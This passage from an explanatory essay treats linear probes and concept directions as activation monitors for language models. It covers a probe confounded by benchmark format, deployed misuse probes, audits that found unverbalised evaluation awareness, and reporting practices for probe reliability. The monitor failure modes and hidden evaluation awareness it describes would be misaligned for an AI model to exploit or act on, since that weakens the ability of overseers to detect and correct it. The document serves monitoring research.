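| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

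The first probe had learned to detect the format. Repeated runs would not have exposed this, because every new sample from the usual two groups contains the same confound. The error on rewritten requests was above 94% at every layer Devbunova tested.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the evidence is limited. The probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise each group instead. For example, the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, which may have a recognisable style. A fifth group, from a source absent from the training data, would be a better test.

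Even if a direction is identifiable and has no obvious confound, the network may also hold the same information elsewhere. An overseer can check this by removing the direction and fitting a new probe.

### What developers use now

Developers already use activations to oversee publicly available models. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini to limit misuse. In their tests, combining a probe with a language model gave the lowest error, although the uncertainty in this comparison was wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to the language model.

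*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

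Not all of these tools depend on a concept direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed awareness of being evaluated that didn't appear in the model's output, and the researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Simple directions are still useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

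The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### What to report with a direction

Researchers who publish or deploy a concept direction could make its reliability much easier to judge with a few routine measurements:

1. Compute the direction from at least ten separate samples of examples. If the method has random starting weights, also repeat it with different starting weights on one fixed sample. State which choices each seed controls. Seeing an alternative that appears in only 5% of runs, with 95% probability, takes 59 runs, which is affordable for a linear probe once the activations are stored.
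2. Publish the whole matrix of cosines between runs and its eigenvalues, because an average cosine can hide separate groups.
3. Apply every run's probe to data that differ from the training data in known ways, such as length, format or source. Report how far each probe's average score moves and how often the probes give different verdicts at the threshold intended for use.
4. Include a control direction. For a monitor, this could be a probe trained to detect the most likely confound, such as benchmark format. If its verdicts match the monitor's, the monitor may be detecting the confound. For steering, compare the vector with a random one of the same length, and test subtraction as well as addition.
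5. Decide in advance what to do when the runs disagree.

The rule for handling disagreement between probes affects the error rates. Suppose ten probes each flag 2% of harmless inputs. If any one alarm triggers a review, between 2% and 20% of harmless inputs will be reviewed, depending on how much the alarms overlap. Requiring all ten to agree reduces false alarms but misses any harmful input that even one probe fails to flag. Whatever the rule, the overseer should set thresholds for the whole committee rather than for each probe separately. The overseer could also send only the disputed inputs to a person or a stronger model, much as Kramár and colleagues' probe passes on uncertain cases.

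If the runs form separate groups, researchers making a claim about representation should report a direction for each group and not call any one of them the model's representation of the concept.

### Is one validated probe good enough?

There is a good case that a monitor doesn't need all this. It is used to sort inputs, and one can measure directly how well it does so. If its error rates are low on realistic test data, it doesn't matter that another seed would have produced a different vector. Kramár and colleagues' results support this view, since the probe's design mattered about 13 times as much as the choice of seed typically did. They advise developers to prioritize finding a better design over extensive seed tuning. Nanda argues more broadly that researchers should judge interpretability work by objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals.

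The argument is sound when the test data resemble the inputs the monitor will be used on, and when nobody uses the monitor's success to justify steering with the same vector or to make claims about representation. But overseers often worry most about rare or unseen behavior, such as a new form of deception, and they may have no labelled examples of it. Without labels, they can't measure error rates, but they can still measure how much probes disagree. Extra linear probes take little compute to train and run, and Kramár and colleagues themselves recommend trying several seeds because results can vary substantially between them.

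Agreement on unlabelled inputs is much weaker evidence than a low error rate, though. Ten copies of Devbunova's first probe would have agreed on every rewritten request and misclassified 94.5% of them. An overseer with time for only one more check would usually learn more from a small labelled test set that separates the concept from its most likely confound than from another ten seeds.
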